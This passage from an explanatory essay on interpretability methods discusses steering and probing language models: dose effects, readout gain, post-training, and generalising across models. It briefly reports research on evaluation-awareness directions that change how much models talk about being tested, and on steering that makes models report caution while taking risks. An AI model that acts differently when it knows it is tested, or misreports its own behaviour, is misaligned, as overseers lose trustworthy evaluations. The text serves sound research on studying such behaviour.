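Larger doses can damage a model's general abilities. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, writing styles and impersonations of famous people. As the dose increased, the intended behaviour first became stronger and then weaker, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. Coherence averaged 49 out of 100 over all trials, compared with about 88 when they asked for the behaviour in the prompt instead. A model in that state might refuse fewer requests only because it no longer writes sensible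 replies. Researchers can check for this by testing unrelated abilities at every dose.

The token at which a researcher steers also matters. Laubrock averaged the activations for two classes of text at the token where the model produces its answer, then steered at that same token by adding the difference between the averages. If the answer depends roughly linearly on those activations, adding this difference must reproduce the difference already present in the answers. Across the 25 tests, the difference produced by steering and the one already present had a correlation of 0.91. Such an experiment mostly measures the original association again. Steering earlier in the prompt would be a more independent test.

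### Three slopes side by side

Suppose a researcher has measured the between-model slope, the within-model slope and the intervention slope, which is the effect of changing the feature directly. All three are in percentage points of behaviour per unit of feature strength. The table gives some possible results.

| Between models | Within a model | Under intervention | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
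| 10 | 10 | 10 | The feature drives the behaviour and accounts for differences between both prompts and models. |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | A common cause, such as safety training, acts on whole models. |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | Common causes act at both levels, or the researcher intervened in the wrong place. |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | The feature drives the behaviour, but other differences between models cancel its effect on their averages. |
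| 10 | 0 | 10 | The feature can drive the behaviour, but noise or another property of the prompts hides this within models. |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | The feature accounts for about a fifth of the trend between models. |

The explanations assume that the slopes are precise and in the same units. Also, an intervention slope measured with a large change may not apply to small changes. If steering by ten units raises refusals by 20 points, the average is 2 points per unit, but the first nine units may have had no effect.

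Agreement between the two slopes can also mislead. The average intervention slope and the between-model slope could both be 10 by coincidence, even if half of the models respond at 20 points per unit and the other half don't respond at all. The researcher therefore needs the intervention slope for each model, for the same reason that a multilevel regression needs varying slopes.

### Feature strength and readout gain

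A model's readout is the processing between its representation of a concept and its answer. In the simplest case,

behaviour = readout gain × feature strength.

The readout gain is the amount of behaviour that a model produces per unit of the feature. If two models both have a feature strength of 4, but their gains are 5 and 10 percentage points per unit, they will show the behaviour on 20 and 40 per cent of prompts. The feature's strength can't explain this difference because it is the same in both models.

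A between-model correlation can't separate the two factors. In the invented models below, both rise together.

| Model | Feature strength | Readout gain (points per unit) | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 5% |
| B | 2 | 10 | 20% |
| C | 3 | 15 | 45% |

The correlation between feature strength and behaviour is 0.99, and the between-model slope is 20 points per unit, but no model has a gain of 20. Based on the slope, raising model A's feature strength from 1 to 3 should increase the behaviour by 40 points, but it would increase by only 10.

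We can divide the gap between two models exactly:

gap = (average gain × difference in strength) + (average strength × difference in gain).

For A and C, this gives 10 × 2 + 2 × 10 = 40. Half of the gap comes from the difference in the feature's strength and half from the difference in gain. If the gains were instead 30, 15 and 10, all three models would show the behaviour on 30 per cent of prompts, so there would be no trend between models even though the feature produced all of the behaviour in each.

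Separating how strong a feature is from how much a model uses it requires a common unit of activation across models. If model A's activations were made ten times larger without affecting its answers, its gain (the change in behaviour per unit of activation) would fall to a tenth, and the model would appear to have a strong feature that it hardly used. Comparing gains works best between checkpoints of one model, because they start from the same weights and often keep similar feature directions.

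Even within a single model, the strength of a representation may not predict how well it can steer behaviour. Across 50 behaviours, Bas and Novak found a correlation of −0.045 between how far apart the positive and negative examples were and how strongly steering produced the behaviour.

Lin and colleagues found that increasing the steering strength affected some models much more than others. Raising it from 0.6 to 1.5 increased the average shift in Phi-4-mini's decisions from 11.8 to 16.4 per cent of the possible range, while the shift in Gemma-3 4B stayed at about 23 per cent. Gemma's shift was larger than Phi-4-mini's at either strength, although Lin and colleagues describe the Gemma models as nearly invariant to the intervention. Either the effect had already levelled off at the lowest strength, or even a slight disturbance changes many of Gemma's decisions. The strengths were also raw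 multiples of each direction, so 1.5 may be a much larger disturbance in one model than in another.

The evaluation-awareness study by Heidari and colleagues shows why a stable direction doesn't establish a stable effect. After supervised fine-tuning, the "this is a test" directions from successive Olmo checkpoints were almost identical, with cosines of at least 0.998. They were less similar to the base models' directions, with cosines of 0.72 for the smaller model and 0.83 for the larger. Steering along these directions changed how much the models talked about being tested, but the size of the change varied between models and training stages.

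The study also rules out theaim that probe scores were only weakly linked to individual answers because the probe read the activations before the model started writing. Reading them at the end of the answer gave results no better than random directions. A measure that also detects curved relationships was close to zero, so the link was not merely curved.

### Post-training can change the readout

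Laubrock's study is the most direct evidence that gain can change while a probe's score stays the same. It covers six open base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. In one task, the models judged whether negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", were true. In each base model, a probe at the token where the model produced its answer separated true from false statements perfectly. The table shows how well the models' own answers separated the two, with Laubrock's scores converted to AUROC.

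| | OLMo 2 7B | Apertus 1.5 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, before and after fine-tuning | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Answers of the base model | 0.71 | 0.27 |
| Answers after supervised fine-tuning | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The Apertus base model tended to favour "true" more for false statements than for true ones, as if its gain were negative. Fine-tuning reversed this, but the probe's score didn't change, so the score could not have predicted any of the improvement across these checkpoints.

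Laubrock patched activations from the fine-tuned models into the base models to find where the improvement was. At layer 16 of 32, replacing only the activations after the statement (those for the instruction to answer and the answer cue) raised the AUROC of the OLMo 2 base model's answers from 0.67 to 0.99 on a subset of the statements, and that of Apertus from 0.27 to 1.00.

However, fine-tuning changed how OLMo 2 represented negated statements, not just the readout. Replacing only the activations for the statement itself at layer 12 transferred 82 per cent of the improvement, although all the later layers belonged to the base model. The probe couldn't detect this change in representation because its score was already at the maximum. In Apertus, the same replacement transferred at most 23 per cent.

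Fine-tuning can also make the readout worse. The same models judged whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Probes separated the two well, with typical AUROCs from 0.83 for short chat messages to above 0.99 for textbook summaries. The models' answers were much less accurate, and post-training reduced their accuracy further in 14 of 18 comparisons between a base model and its final version. On textbook summaries, for example, the AUROC of Gemma 3 12B's answers fell from 0.88 to 0.68. The results for individual models depended on the wording of the question.

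In a further experiment, Laubrock added 1,994 correctly labelled judgements about news articles to the OLMo 2 base model's fine-tuning data. This raised the AUROC of its answers on other newspaper texts to 0.94, compared with 0.48 with random labels. On chat messages it lowered the AUROC to 0.34, because the signs of AI writing in news don't carry over to chat. Probe results on the texts themselves changed little, so the small amount of training mostly changed how the model used what it already represented.

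### Knowing what someone wants without acting on it

Kwon's study of people who share their work compares different models rather than checkpoints. The messages in each pair ended with the same words, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now," but differed in an earlier sentence that conveyed whether the sender wanted recognition or criticism. A probe identified the sender's wish perfectly in all six models, even with phrasings that were not in its training data. A classifier that used only the words was right 48 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance.

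The models differed in whether they acted on this information. The table gives the percentage of replies that respected a wish for recognition by not offering criticism.

| Model | Probe accuracy | Wish respected by default | Wish respected after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 60% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 100% | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 82% | 90% |
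| Mistral-7B | 100% | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 100% | 93% | 96% |

Probe accuracy is the same in every model, so it can't correlate with anything or explain the range of 57 to 93 per cent. Differences in gain could explain it, but so could differences in feature strength, which can exist even when probe scores are perfect. The models may also differ in how readily they offer criticism regardless of what the sender wants, which the simple equation for gain leaves out.

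Steering clearly improved the first three models. The others changed less, but they also had less room to improve, so their small changes don't show that they have a low gain. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probe was already perfect at layer 24, but steering there left the rate at 67 per cent. Steering at layer 28 raised it to 100 per cent. Changing a concept at a layer where it is easy to read therefore doesn't always affect the answer.

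### Separate directions for self-report and behaviour

Two directions with the same label can have high gains for different behaviours. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared what four models reported about their willingness to take risks with what they did in two games. The player turns over cards in one game and pumps up a balloon in the other. In both, continuing offers more reward but a higher risk of losing it.

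The researchers derived directions from several sources and applied the same steering to the games and to two questionnaires. They measured each effect in standard deviations of the effects of random directions, and counted a result as clear only if it reached at least 3.5 standard deviations. The table shows the medians.

| Source of the direction | Effect on choices | Effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|
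| The model's own choices in the games | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of people who take risks | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Broad personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |
| Instructions to take or avoid risks in a game | 6.2 | 6.9 and 33.4 on the two questionnaires |

Directions from descriptions of people changed what the models reported about themselves but not what they did. Directions from the models' choices did the reverse. Only the instructions seemed to affect both, and much of their effect on choices came from words about quantity, such as "as many cards as possible". Removing 12 directions for such surface cues left 32 per cent of the effect on choices.

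They also combined a direction that moved choices with one that moved self-reports, reversing the sign of one. Depending on the model, 69 to 89 per cent of these combinations moved choices and self-reports opposite ways, so a model might report more caution while taking more risks. A strong correlation between an internal measure of risk-taking and questionnaire answers would therefore be weak grounds for predicting risky actions.

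### Three objections to interventions

One objection to steering is that it creates activations no prompt would produce, so the model's behaviour may reveal little about how it normally works. Small doses reduce this problem, as does patching, because the inserted activations come from a real run. But real activations can still form an unnatural combination. Laubrock joined the first eight layers of the fine-tuned Apertus model to the later layers of its base model and tested the result on textbook summaries. The hybrid's AUROC was 0.36, lower than either original model's (0.49 and 0.62). On a factual task that fine-tuning had barely affected, similar hybrids scored within or close to the range of the originals, although answers on that task were far from chance and so harder to disturb.

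Another objection is that a direction usually carries more than one concept, as with the words about quantity in the risk-taking study. In Kwon's study, the dose that made models respect a wish for recognition also suppressed criticism that users had explicitly requested. The rate of this criticism fell from 77 to 7 per cent in one Qwen model and from 80 to 12 in another, but only from 68 to 42 in Llama. Kwon argues that the direction still represents intent, because it was nearly at right angles to a direction for offering feedback. That is some evidence, but later layers could give two such directions similar effects.

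Researchers can respond by removing known components from a direction and testing what remains, or by choosing prompts where only one of the concepts is present. Both methods can still miss concepts the researchers haven't thought of. Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge that if they missed any surface cues, the remaining 32 per cent is an overestimate.

Ablation has a different problem, because other components may compensate for the one removed. When Kwon disabled attention heads one at a time, at most one more reply out of 16 respected the sender's wish, and disabling a head from an early layer did equally well. This suggests that no single head was responsible. In the risk-taking study, removing any one of the other families of directions left 72 to 76 per cent of the effect of personality descriptions on self-reports. Removing them together left only 7 per cent for descriptions of risk-takers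 and 33 per cent for broad profiles.

A null result from ablating one feature is weak evidence that the feature has no role, because other components may compensate for its loss. Removing several components together is a better test of compensation but is more likely to cause general damage. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed all 12 surface-cue directions from the models' activations, steering no longer affected self-reports. Removing 12 random directions left 99 per cent of the effect. But removing the surface-cue directions also changed the answers of unsteered models, so it may have disrupted the ability to answer questionnaires at all.

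### From one model to many

A successful intervention in one model establishes a causal effect in that model, for the prompts and doses tested. To support a claim about many models, researchers need to repeat the intervention in models from unrelated families. They should find the direction by the same procedure, choose doses on a comparable scale, and run the controls in every model. The layer and dose may differ between models, but researchers should choose them on separate prompts. Kwon chose them this way for two of the six models, and the effect held on new items in both.

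Suppose a share p of all models would respond to an intervention, and a researcher tests n unrelated models chosen at random. The probability that all n respond is pⁿ. If they all respond, we can rule out values of p for which pⁿ is below 5 per cent.

| Unrelated models tested, all responding | Smallest plausible share of models that respond |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 4 | 47% |
| 14 | 81% |

One success could therefore occur even if the change has an effect in only a small minority of models. The risk-taking study used four models, and even with four successes, about half of all models might not respond. If the tested models are related, they provide less evidence than the table implies.

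A broad claim may also generalise better than a detailed one. Laubrock traced the improvement on negated statements in four models from three developers. In all four, the activations after the statement carried the improvement from about the middle of the network onwards. In the earlier layers, the statement's own activations could transfer at most 82 per cent of the improvement in OLMo 2, 45 per cent in Gemma 3 12B, 23 per cent in Apertus and 19 per cent in Gemma 3 4B, so a detailed account based on OLMo 2 alone would have been wrong for the others.

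Even if changing the feature affected behaviour in every model, that wouldn't explain why the models behave differently. To find out why, a researcher could set one model's feature strength to another's level and measure how much of the gap in behaviour closes. In the invented example, model C's rate of the behaviour is 40 percentage points higher than model A's. Raising A's feature strength to C's level would close 10 points of the gap, while lowering C's to A's level would close 30. If the models had the same gain, both changes would close the same amount. If feature strength is measured on a common scale, these results would show that the same change in strength affects C's behaviour three times as much as A's.
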